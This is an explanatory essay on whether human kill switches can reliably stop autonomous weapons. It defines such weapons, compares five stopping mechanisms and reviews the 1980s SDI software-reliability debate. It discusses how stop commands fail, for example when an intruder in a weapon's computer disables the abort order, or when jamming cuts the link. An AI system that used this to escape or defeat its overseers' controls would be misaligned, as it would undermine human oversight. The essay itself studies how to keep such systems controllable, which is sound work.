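# Can a human kill switch reliably control autonomous weapons?

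## What an autonomous weapon is and what a kill switch has to do

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A kill switch is any means by which people can halt, disarm or destroy such a weapon after activating it. Armed forces have fielded autonomous weapons since at least the early 1990s, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or to hunt radars. People have argued since 1985 over whether they can reliably stop a weapon that runs on software, beginning with a dispute over the computers of a planned American missile shield.

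A kill switch has to make up for faulty software, yet it is often partly software itself. A second safeguard seems sensible because designers cannot foresee every situation a weapon will meet and struggle to show that a large program contains no errors. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published by Defense One, notes that a software kill switch keeps a weapon under control only while the communications link works and the weapon still responds to commands. A fault in the weapon's computer, or an enemy who has broken into it, can cause the wrong attack and disable the stop command at the same time.

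### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). It calls selecting and attacking targets a weapon's "critical functions" and considers a weapon autonomous if it performs both without human intervention, however simple its electronics. A person gives the weapon a general target profile, such as the radio signature of a type of radar, and the weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to that profile. The user therefore does not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

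States are discussing a common definition under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. The *Rolling text* (2025) of their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person has set the target's parameters. The group adopted a final set of elements on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced many last-minute changes, so the *Rolling text*, which dates from December 2025, is only a guide to the final wording.

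A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. Under the American directive, the person may choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A homing missile that nobody steers after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if crews fire it so that it is unlikely to find anything except the chosen target. Some cases are hard to classify. The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers a search for each of them.

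Writers on the subject often describe the person's position by reference to a "loop" of decisions. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, distinguished three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for approval before it goes on. Anduril's Altius drone is an example: its software can recognise and track targets, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, the operator makes the final decision to attack.
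- With a human on the loop, the machine continues unless a person intervenes. The American Patriot air-defence system has a mode of this kind for attacks that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the machine and step in before it acts. The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, is the usual example.

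These terms are not agreed legal categories (Outlook India, 2026), and a military can move the same hardware from one to another by changing its orders. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", although its crews reportedly work "in the loop".

Until recently, almost all autonomous weapons in service worked under real-time supervision, and most stayed in one place and attacked only objects. The ICRC cited a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Drones are changing this. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous munition, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets without any link to an operator. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in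 Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India reported that operators had sent it towards the station and that software on board then appears to have picked the exact target. The report relies on Ukrainian officials, specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it.

American doctrine is also shifting. Bloomberg reporters read a revised targeting manual from April 2026 that describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV). A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

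### Five kinds of kill switch

The term "kill switch" can refer to at least five ways for people to stop a weapon, and each depends on something different.

- Withheld approval. The weapon attacks only after a person consents, so a refusal stops it, and so does silence. This works only if the software treats silence as refusal even when the link has gone dead. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the predecessor of the present directive, accordingly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves after losing communications. Approval also depends on what the operator can see, and it is of no further use once the operator has given it.
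- An abort order by radio. This needs a working link, a receiver on the weapon and software that still acts on the order. An enemy who jams the link defeats it.
- A built-in limit of time or area. The weapon shuts itself down after a set period, or when it leaves a set zone. It needs no link and no attentive operator. It does need an accurate clock or position, and jamming can disturb satellite navigation as well as radio. Someone must also have chosen the limit well, since any wrong attack inside it goes ahead.
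- A destruct charge. An explosive destroys the weapon, either on command or when a preset condition occurs. Designers can give the charge its own receiver, battery and firing circuit, so that it does not rely on the targeting computer. A charge fired on command still needs a radio link, and any charge adds hazards of its own: it may go off by accident, and the wreckage has to land somewhere.
- Physical disconnection. A person cuts the power or disables the launcher by hand. No software has to cooperate, but someone must be within reach. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents and killed the pilots. The operators, as Defense One observed, had physical access to the system and could disable it to prevent further losses of this kind. Nobody can do that to a drone over enemy territory.

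The most dependable of these therefore can't be used on the weapons that travel farthest from their operators. A commander who sends a drone deep behind the front has to rely on a radio order, a preset limit or a charge. In heavy jamming, the preset limit may be the only one that works.

The states' draft of December 2025 leaves the choice among these methods open. It asks governments to ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. On a plain reading, a weapon that switches itself off after an hour would satisfy that clause even if nobody could deactivate it sooner. Other clauses would restrict the duration, the area and the number of attacks. None of these clauses is binding so far. At their conference in November 2026, states agreed to work out a possible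 accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

### The five steps of a commanded stop

A supervisor who wants to stop a weapon needs an understanding of what is going on, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, which may be a communication link or physical controls. That list is the ICRC's. Set out in the order of events, for a weapon at a distance, it becomes a chain of five steps:

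1. Someone notices that the weapon is misbehaving.
2. That person decides to stop it.
3. They send the order.
4. The weapon receives the order.
5. The weapon carries it out before the harm is done.

The deadline in the last step applies to the whole chain. Every second an operator spends working out whether the weapon is at fault leaves less time for the order to travel and take effect. Scharre identifies both delays, in communications and in human understanding, and calls the harm a failing weapon could do in the meantime its damage potential. The American directive includes the deadline in its definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon, which is one designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

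The five steps together are less reliable than any one of them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed about 95% of the time. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the result is about 77%, so operators would fail to stop nearly one malfunction in four. For all five to succeed 99% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. If four steps succeed 99% of the time but the radio link works only half the time, the order succeeds in about 48% of cases. These figures are illustrative and do not come from measurements of a real weapon.

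Even an imperfect switch can be worth having. If a weapon malfunctioned on one mission in 1,000 and its operators could stop it 95% of the time, a malfunction would go unstopped about once in 20,000 missions.

All of these calculations assume that the steps are independent, which can be wrong in two ways. First, the steps may depend on one another. For example, a tired operator may be slow both to notice a problem and to decide what to do. The effect is limited, because five steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed between 75% and 95% of the time, however they are related. More seriously, the steps may depend on the malfunction. A crew can measure in exercises how often a healthy weapon receives and carries out a stop order, but it needs to know how often a weapon does so after something has already gone wrong. If the cause is an intruder in the weapon's computer, or a crash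 in a program that also handles incoming commands, the 99% success rate measured on the range is little guide to how often the weapon will obey in an emergency.

The other kinds of switch depend on fewer steps. Withholding approval requires no order to stop, because the weapon does not attack until a person orders it to, but that person must still recognise a bad target. A built-in limit does not rely on a person, so only the weapon's own mechanism has to work.

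### Coding errors and specification errors

Software can go wrong in two ways, and a kill switch works better against one than the other. Engineers write a specification, which states what a program is supposed to do, and then write the program. A coding error makes the program depart from its specification, while a specification error is a mistake in the specification itself, which the program then follows exactly.

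Suppose a weapon is specified to attack any radar transmitter with a certain pulse pattern inside a certain square of the map for two hours. If a programmer reverses a sign in the coordinates and the weapon searches the neighbouring square, that is a coding error, and comparing the program with its specification could reveal it. But if the code is flawless and a civilian harbour inside the correct square uses a radar of the same make, the weapon attacks the harbour. The program has met its specification, which doesn't exclude the harbour because nobody thought of it.

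Both cases end in what the American directive calls an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The directive lists "software coding errors" and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as separate causes of failure, along with human error, jamming, decoys and several others. Scharre wrote that autonomous systems do "precisely what they are programmed to do", which can be useful or dangerous depending on whether the instructions suit the situation.

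The specification error is often harder for a supervisor to catch. A weapon searching the wrong square shows up on a map display, but the weapon that attacks the harbour is in the right place at the right time, and its status display looks normal. The operator will notice the mistake only if they know something about the harbour that the weapon's designers did not. The switch can also be badly specified, since a two-hour limit that works perfectly won't prevent harm that takes ten minutes.

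Machine learning makes the distinction harder to draw. The ICRC found that most autonomous weapons in service in 2019 ran on simple written rules. A program that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures has no written rule for what a tank looks like. When it mistakes a tractor for a tank, there may be no faulty line of code and no precise requirement that the program has violated.

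### Four positions

Experts disagree about how to respond to these problems. The computer scientist David Parnas argued in 1985 that nobody could justifiably trust the software the US Strategic Defense Initiative would need. Others hold that careful design and realistic testing can make weapons software reliable enough for its task, even if it is never perfect. A third approach is to accept that the software will sometimes fail and rely on a supervising person to stop the weapon before the damage grows. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and would restrict the rest (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

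## The case that weapons software cannot be trusted

On 28 June 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). President Reagan had announced the programme in March 1983, asking scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The panel had to identify the computing problems that engineers would need to solve before a missile shield could work. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation letter to explain why he distrusted the shield's software.

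Parnas had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, including more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and had not previously objected to defence research. He did not discuss the politics of the shield. In his last essay, he responded to the suggestion that SDI deserved its money even if the shield never worked, because the programme would pay for good computer science. He argued that military funding of such research was inefficient and ineffective.

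The software in dispute would have managed the whole battle. It had to detect an attack, work out where the missiles came from and where they were heading, assign sensors and weapons to each one, tell warheads from decoys, control the weapons, and check whether each shot had succeeded. A Pentagon study team estimated that this would take 6 to 10 million lines of code, according to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987). The software would have had to fire the first shots within about 90 seconds of a launch, leaving people almost no role.

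### Why programs behave less predictably than bridges

Most traditional engineering deals with things that change smoothly. If a lorry slightly heavier than usual crosses a bridge, the bridge bends slightly more. Engineers describe this behaviour with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input always produces a small change in the output. Parnas wrote that the mathematics rules out hidden surprises as long as every part stays within its normal operating range.

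Software gives no guarantee that a small error will have only a small effect. A program moves between separate states, each a combination of all the values it holds in memory, and changing a single value can make it run different instructions. Borning gives the example of five nuclear reactors that shut down in 1979 after an error was found in a program that predicted how well they would survive earthquakes. One routine added numbers with their signs when it should have ignored the signs, so +5 and −5, for instance, would give 0 instead of 10.

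Engineers can trust a device with separate states if it has only a few, because they can test them all. A controller with ten on-off settings has 1,024 combinations. One with 100 settings has about 10³⁰, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Computer chips also have vast numbers of states, but manufacturers build them from many copies of a few small circuits and can test each kind exhaustively. Programs seldom have this repetitive structure.

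Parnas considered two remedies. The first was to divide a large program into small modules and analyse each one completely. He wrote that this helps, but that the modules interact in more ways than anyone can hold in mind, and that a good division is hard to find. The second was to replace continuous mathematics with formal logic, which can describe abrupt changes. But the logical description of a real program was often harder to understand than the program. Parnas called the difference between software and other engineering fundamental, and he did not expect better technology to remove it.

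### How software becomes reliable

Programmers in 1985 mostly worked by writing down the computer's steps in order. Parnas thought this method suited only problems "too small to matter". Once a program has branches and loops, its author must remember every route the computer could have taken to each point, and sooner or later forgets one. When several computers run at once, there is no single sequence to follow, and only extensive testing can begin to sort out the possibilities.

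Large programs therefore become reliable late, after people have used and corrected them. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to modify software. In Vietnam, people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Even a minor change to an aircraft's program required extensive ground tests and then flights in near-battle conditions, and faults still appeared in combat. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* makes the same claim about missile defence more generally, and adds that a slight change in operating conditions can expose new errors.

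Borning quotes an estimate that fixing a software error has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new one. At those rates, ridding a program of 100 errors would take about 125 to 200 fixes on average, if testers found all the new ones. A fix also delayed the first space shuttle launch at the last minute. The shuttle carried four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system. A patch for an earlier timing fault left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when the crew turned the system on. This fault was possible only because the shuttle used several computers for safety.

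### Why SDI's software could not mature

The shield could not have gone through any such process. Engineers could test parts of it and run simulations, but a full test under realistic conditions would have required something close to a nuclear war. Programmers also could not have repaired the software during its first real use, because Parnas expected the war to last 30 to 90 minutes.

Software that aims weapons uses assumptions about its targets to recognise them, to decide how often to take a reading and to filter out noise. The Americans did not know the characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys, and the Soviets could change some of them on the day of battle. So nobody could write a trustworthy specification, however good the programmers were.

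Designers often plan for broken components by making a system "fail-soft", so that it keeps running at reduced capacity. Parnas had seen this succeed only when the likely failures were predictable from experience and components failed rarely and independently. The system also needed spare capacity and deadlines that could slip without lasting harm. An enemy who attacks sensors and communication links together can knock out many components at once, in ways that designers could not predict from past faults.

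The program had to finish its calculations on time, but engineers could not work out the worst case beforehand because the number of calculations depended on how many missiles and decoys arrived. The software also had to connect many kinds of sensors and weapons. Most of these would have large programs of their own, which their makers would keep changing separately.

### Better methods, artificial intelligence and proof

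Parnas devoted four of his essays to techniques that might seem to make weapons software trustworthy. He had worked on better programming methods himself and expected them to reduce errors. But they could not supply the missing knowledge of the enemy's weapons or replace a realistic test.

Artificial intelligence in 1985 often meant programs built on rules of thumb collected from human experts. Parnas considered such rules inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers added a new rule whenever they found a case the old ones did not cover, which made the program's behaviour hard to predict. Today's weapons more often use software that has learned from examples, so his criticism of hand-written rules does not apply directly, although his complaint about unpredictability does.

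Parnas thought automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a specification, was only a new name for programming in a more convenient language. Someone still has to say exactly what the program should do, and nobody could do that for SDI.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, faced the same obstacle, and the size of SDI's software added another. Researchers were then verifying programs of about 500 lines. SDI's software would have been at least 12,000 times as long, and difficulty tends to grow faster than length. Researchers have since verified much larger programs, but a proof still needs a specification.

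### A claim about confidence

Parnas wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", which is not a prediction that the shield would fail. The software might have worked the first time, but nobody could have known that beforehand, when a government would have had to decide how far to rely on it. Borning reasoned that if the shield was not trustworthy, the United States would be unwise to give up its nuclear missiles, so the shield could not make such weapons obsolete. He argued that there was considerable doubt that complex military systems could reach the reliability required of a system that might help start a nuclear war, but he did not try to prove that they would fail.

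The conclusion depends heavily on how much confidence the task requires. Parnas took his standard from Reagan's goal, which required extremely high confidence that the system would work when needed. Someone who wanted the shield only to stop some missiles, or to make an attacker less sure of success, could accept the same facts about software and still want to build it. Replies came quickly, and that August Parnas and the AI pioneer John McCarthy both took part in an exchange in the RISKS Forum (1985), an online digest about computer hazards. The Office of Technology Assessment later gave Congress its own assessment, *SDI* (1988).

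Parnas also limited his conclusion to SDI. He wrote that it rested on "characteristics peculiar to this particular effort" and not on objections to weapons in general. Military aircraft also depended on software, but their makers could fly them in near-battle conditions and fix what went wrong. Anyone who cites Parnas against autonomous weapons therefore has to show that those weapons share the features that made him think SDI was hopeless.

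### The gap between the model and the world

Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox and in Stanford's philosophy department, wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) for a symposium on accidental nuclear war that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. He asked what a proof of a program's correctness actually proves, and his argument applies beyond SDI.

Smith wrote that designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that the computer will deal with. A model of traffic, for example, includes how long a car takes to cross a junction but leaves out the tempers of taxi drivers. Both the specification and the program use the terms of this model, so a proof that the program agrees with the specification does not show whether the model fits the world. Smith's main example was an American warning radar in Greenland that in 1960 reported the rising moon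 as a Soviet missile attack. Its designers had not thought of the moon, so a proof of the program would probably not have revealed the problem.

Even in simple arithmetic, a program can meet its specification without doing what the programmer intended. Suppose the specification requires a program to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets this requirement and gives it the number 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows because it doesn't exclude 1. If the specification is changed to exclude 1, the next version could return −1 and −14. Smith proposed that computer scientists call what such proofs show "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He still thought the proofs very useful, because trying to construct one forces people to state their model explicitly and often uncovers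 mistakes.

Physical objects are harder to specify than numbers. A contract for a refrigerator might state its temperature, power consumption and price, and still allow the supplier to deliver a cold plastic bag. The contract would also have to say that the refrigerator must be sturdy and must not fling projectiles when someone opens the door, and cover the customer who puts a running toaster inside and complains about the temperature. People fill these gaps with common sense, which computers lacked. A weapon's specification can have similar gaps, such as the overlooked harbour radar described earlier.

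Simulation does not reliably reveal what a model leaves out, because engineers build the simulation from the same kind of model. If they left the moon out of the radar's model, they will probably leave it out of the simulated sky too. This is the strongest reason for insisting on trials in real conditions. Smith observed that SDI's software would never, "God willing", have such a trial.

Smith wrote that proofs cannot cover much human behaviour, so designers must choose between keeping people out of the system, which gives more confidence in how it will perform, and letting them intervene to catch serious errors. One way round this is to specify only how the machine responds to its operators. Engineers might then prove that pressing a stop button cuts a drone's motor, but not that anyone will press it when the drone heads for the wrong target. Smith did not see people as a complete remedy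 either, because they also reason from partial models. He was as uneasy about requiring a person to make a grave decision in a few seconds as he was about giving that decision to a machine, and he suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons down.

This argument alone cannot rule out any particular weapon, because it applies to every program that acts in the world. All such programs rely on a model, including those that help to land airliners. Smith accepted this. People trust these programs because they have performed fairly well for a long time in the place where they are used, and because some failures can be tolerated. The objection is strong only where that experience is missing or a single failure would be intolerable.

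### Allied arguments and the first robot weapons

Others had raised the problem before Parnas resigned. *Software for ballistic missile defense* (Lin, 1985) replaced a widely circulated draft of February 1985 whose title asked whether military software for missile defence was "an insoluble problem". That June, the computer scientist Jonathan Jacky wrote about SDI's computing problems in The Atlantic. He later reprinted the article in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, with other pieces from 1985 to 1987. In December 1985, Herbert Lin wrote about the subject for general readers in Scientific American. The introduction to his article, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, warned that reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible".

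Borning considered specification the main long-term barrier to reliable complex systems. He argued that testing could not fully overcome it, because designers test for the circumstances they anticipate and the unexpected ones cause the worst trouble. The Eastport Study Group, another panel that advised the Pentagon, had proposed replacing one tightly coordinated shield with loosely linked battle stations. Borning replied that each station would still have to perform all the shield's functions, and that the stations would also affect one another. For example, when one station destroyed a warhead, this could create noise in another's sensors. He argued that only realistic battle conditions could reveal the effects of such interactions.

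Borning then applied the argument to an autonomous weapon. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme whose planned products included a robot vehicle for long-distance reconnaissance and attack missions. Borning held that the same limits applied whether or not the designers used artificial intelligence. A program built on experts' rules would probably respond usefully only in situations the experts had anticipated, and nobody could be confident in such a program before extensive testing in actual use. Such testing was at least conceivable for a vehicle, but not for a missile shield.

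### From SDI to autonomous weapons

Fleischman (2015), in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, brought a software engineer's view to the modern debate. His main target was the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that would hold an autonomous weapon to the laws of war and its rules of engagement. His related paper, *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, concludes that such an ethical controller is impossible to achieve. This claim is bolder than Parnas's because it covers a whole class of weapons and holds that the controller cannot exist, whereas Parnas said that nobody could justifiably rely on the software he criticised. The specification problem supports a more modest version of Fleischman's claim. A governor has to recognise civilians and weigh the harm to them, so its designers need a model of the things that are hardest to describe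 in advance.

Fleischman also explained why armed forces are unlikely to keep a person in charge of every attack. An enemy can cut the link between operator and weapon, so armed forces want weapons that can continue alone. Robots save the most labour when one operator controls several, a task that people do badly even in calm conditions. The operator's information may also come from faulty software. In July 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air flight 655 after misidentifying it, and Fleischman attributed the mistake partly to an elementary error in the software that combined the radar data of three ships.

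Part of his objection is moral. He believed that letting a machine kill is incompatible with the respect people owe an adversary and their own humanity. This part of his case does not depend on how reliable the software is.

The engineering argument carries over to some weapons better than others. The table compares SDI with an armed drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself.

| SDI, as Parnas described it | An armed drone today |
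|---|---|
| Nobody could know the targets and decoys before the battle. | Partly true. Makers can study most enemy vehicles beforehand, but the enemy can disguise them, and civilian surroundings vary endlessly. |
| Enemy action made the network of sensors, computers and links unpredictable. | True of a swarm or a drone that depends on its link. Less true of one that carries all its sensors and computing on board. |
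| Realistic testing before use was impossible. | Mostly untrue. Crews can fly the drone against real vehicles on a range, with jamming. They cannot reproduce every place it will fight in. |
| The war was too short for people to intervene or repair the software. | True of the last seconds of an attack. Untrue between flights. |
| Calculations had fixed deadlines but an unpredictable volume. | Partly true. The deadlines are strict, but a drone's camera delivers images at a known rate. |
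| The software was larger than any before it and joined many systems that changed separately. | Untrue of a single drone. More nearly true when an army connects many drones and sensors into one network. |

The biggest difference from SDI is that a drone's maker can learn from its use. An army may launch thousands of drones of the same type, and the maker can study the failures and correct the program for the next batch. Parnas thought SDI could not be made reliable this way. The method has limits in war, however. Smith pointed out that people learn from acting only if they can perceive the result, revise their ideas and recover from small mistakes. A drone that flies without a link and explodes on its target may leave its maker no record of what it hit. The mistakes the maker does discover may already have killed someone, and an enemy who changes his camouflage can make last month's corrections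 obsolete.

SDI and drones also differ in the kind of failure people fear most. The main fear about SDI was that it would let missiles through, and a kill switch can't help when a weapon fails to act. Borning worried about a false activation mostly because it might set off other forces during a crisis. With a drone, the main fear is an unintended engagement, which a stop order could in principle prevent. But the order has to take effect during one flight, which is where the drone most resembles SDI. An operator might have only ten seconds left, and programmers could not correct the software in that time.

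Parnas's reasoning leaves room for a very simple kill switch. He accepted that engineers can trust a device with few states, because they can test every one. A timer or a separate firing circuit may be simple enough. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* similarly recommends that nuclear command systems use no AI, and as little software as possible wherever hardware can give better assurance.

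## The case that weapons software can be made reliable enough

SDI's defenders argued that a large program can do its job despite errors if its designers keep each one from spreading, and that a missile shield could be useful without being perfect. Later defenders of autonomous weapons have instead compared the weapons with the people who would otherwise do the shooting, who also make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes.

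### McCarthy's drafts

John McCarthy, who had helped invent methods of proving programs correct, drafted several replies to SDI's critics in the second half of 1985. The drafts are computer files from Stanford, some with notes to himself between the paragraphs, and they show that he was still working out his position.

In a draft titled *Statement on SDI*, McCarthy (1985) denied that computer science gives any basis for "inherent limitations on software reliability". He was answering the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, who had told *Science* that he saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. McCarthy replied that no principle sets such a limit, and that some large projects had failed and others had succeeded, depending on their planning, management, resources and technical feasibility.

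This answers Ralston better than it answers Parnas, who objected that nobody could know beforehand whether the program would work. Even if no law rules out success, that objection remains. McCarthy's practical proposals came closer to meeting it. In *Computing for SDI*, the earliest of the drafts, McCarthy (1985) suggested testing the software in simulated battles more demanding than a real attack, and proving parts of it correct with a computer checking the proofs. He pointed out that many programs already contain parts for emergencies too dangerous to stage, and that engineers had found ways to make those parts reliable. He also noted that the attacker's decoys would depend on programs that were hard to debug.

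The same draft remarks that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect". A government that relies on a shield must be confident that it will work, but an attacker planning a first strike must be confident that it will fail, and doubtful software can leave both unsure. SDI's managers reasoned similarly. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they never aimed for a leakproof shield, and they meant its first phase to make Soviet planners less sure of the outcome of an attack. This defence of SDI could hold even if Parnas was right about the software. It does not apply to an armed drone, because an enemy's uncertainty about the drone's software does not protect the civilians near its target.

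In December McCarthy tried another approach. A second *Statement on SDI* (1985) claimed that hardware had caused far more failures in the space programme than software, so there should be money and time to spare if SDI's software proved unusually hard. He admitted that he had this impression from reading newspapers, and listed questions for a proper survey, such as what share of failures, delays and costs came from programs. Five weeks later the shuttle Challenger was lost because of a faulty seal in a booster rocket, which fitted his impression. But NASA had been able to fly its spacecraft and correct their programs between missions, so a low rate of software failures there is weak evidence of how reliable a system would be if it first ran in a nuclear war.

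### Eastport's loosely linked shield

After Parnas resigned, the panel finished its work as the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) agreed with him on much. The group expected the software to contain errors "simply because of its inevitable large size", and did not expect automatic programming, proof or artificial intelligence to solve the problem. But it concluded that engineers could develop suitable software within several years if they chose a better overall design for the shield.

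The designs that contractors had shown the panel followed the Fletcher report, a 1983 Pentagon study. As an ideal to reason from, the report described a system in which every sensor and weapon shared complete information, including a file that tracked every object in flight. The contractors treated this ideal almost as a blueprint. They planned the sensors and weapons first and left the controlling software, at less than 5 per cent of the total cost, for later. The Eastport group thought that nobody could build or test software for such a system.

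It proposed a hierarchy like a military chain of command:

- Each sensor or weapon does its own aiming and signal processing.
- Satellites near one another form a "battle group", which combines their observations and divides up the targets. The membership changes as the satellites move along their orbits.
- Each group passes summaries up the hierarchy and receives general orders, which the lower levels turn into detailed instructions.
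- The top of the hierarchy keeps the authority to fight and an overall view of the battle.

The group contrasted this with a bank's computers, which must record every transaction in the right order because one lost payment makes the accounts wrong. A missile shield can tolerate some confusion, such as two stations firing at the same warhead. The group estimated that tight coordination would let the shield destroy only about 20 per cent more warheads, and it was willing to give up that gain for software that engineers could understand.

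Loose links between battle stations would also make testing more informative. Nobody has ever test-fired a whole nuclear arsenal, but if a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect about 80 hits from 100 missiles, because one missile's malfunction does not normally cause another's. If battle stations were equally independent, testing a few would show how well the whole shield would perform, and a fault in one would leave the rest working.

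Parnas answered that the stations would not be independent. A station needs observations from others to track targets accurately and to tell warheads from decoys, so weaker links between stations would do more harm than wasting a few shots. Like Borning, he held that stations can also affect one another indirectly. When one breaks down, its neighbours must handle more targets, and the extra load may overwhelm them. Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, summarises a related point from Parnas's Senate testimony. Spare components help when parts break independently, but a spare copy of a badly designed program has the same flaw as the original.

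The Eastport design therefore protected well against local failures, such as a crashed computer or a broken link, but much less well against a mistake in the specification that every station shared. If the designers had misunderstood Soviet decoys, 20 successful trials against the wrong decoys would not have revealed the mistake.

### The assessment made for Congress

Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment, its own research agency, to judge whether SDI's software was feasible. The agency's advisory panel included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had helped write the Eastport report. In its 1988 assessment, the agency found that both sides expected errors but disagreed about whether the software could avoid a catastrophic failure. It defined such a failure, somewhat arbitrarily, as a fall to 10 per cent or less of expected performance. A shield designed to destroy 10,000 warheads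 would therefore fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer.

The agency saw a "significant probability" that the shield would fail in this way the first time it was used in a real war. It gave no figure, saying only that the probability was large enough to take seriously. It thought the software might fail even the more realistic peacetime tests, and that better methods were unlikely to change this soon. SDI's managers replied that the problems were manageable and that the system could be adequately tested. They added that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system without testing either as a complete system. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, listed the agency's finding among the "incorrect assertions" of SDI's critics.

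The assessment also examined why people trust some software already. It identified seven features that give users confidence, and compared SDI with the telephone network and with Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s. Adams reproduces the comparison:

| Feature | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | Yes | No | No |
| Predictable surroundings | Yes | No | No |
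| Cheap failures | Yes | No | No |
| Settled requirements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Familiar predecessors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simplicity of design | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Careful control of development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The defenders' strongest argument comes from the row on predecessors. For each unmanned spacecraft, NASA needs a new program of 50,000 to 125,000 lines to work out which way the craft is pointing, and the program has to work once the craft is in orbit. Its developers can be confident because they start from an earlier program that worked, reuse many of its parts and change only what the new sensors require. So a program can deserve trust on its first mission if it differs little from one that has already worked.

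The makers of an autonomous weapon can do the same. A company that adds one more radar type to a long-serving radar-hunting weapon has a well-understood predecessor, but it has much less experience to rely on if it replaces the weapon's written rules with software that has learned to recognise vehicles from pictures.

### The telephone network and the space shuttle

McCarthy's favourite example was AT&T's telephone switching software. In a draft letter of 31 July 1985, he wrote that it had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and that it had worked well from the moment it went into operation (McCarthy 1985). Three days earlier he had put the same program at about 10 million lines, so his figures are doubtful. But in a letter to Congress quoted by Adams, people who designed and maintained the network at AT&T's Bell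 Laboratories wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests.

The example became even less convincing on 15 January 1990, when AT&T's long-distance network broke down for about nine hours and roughly half of all calls failed. The cause was an error in recently installed software for recovering from faults. A switching centre detected a fault, restarted and signalled to neighbouring centres that it was back in service. When further messages arrived at the wrong moment, the error made some of those centres restart too. They then sent out messages of their own, and the restarts spread across the country.

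Kill switches are also recovery mechanisms. A stop command is one of the least used parts of a weapon's software, so engineers cannot assume it will work just because the more heavily used parts do.

Still, AT&T's engineers restored the network the same day, and most callers could try again. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the limited harm from a failure as one reason for public trust in telephones. A missile shield that failed for nine hours would be useless, and nobody can undo a drone's attack on the wrong building.

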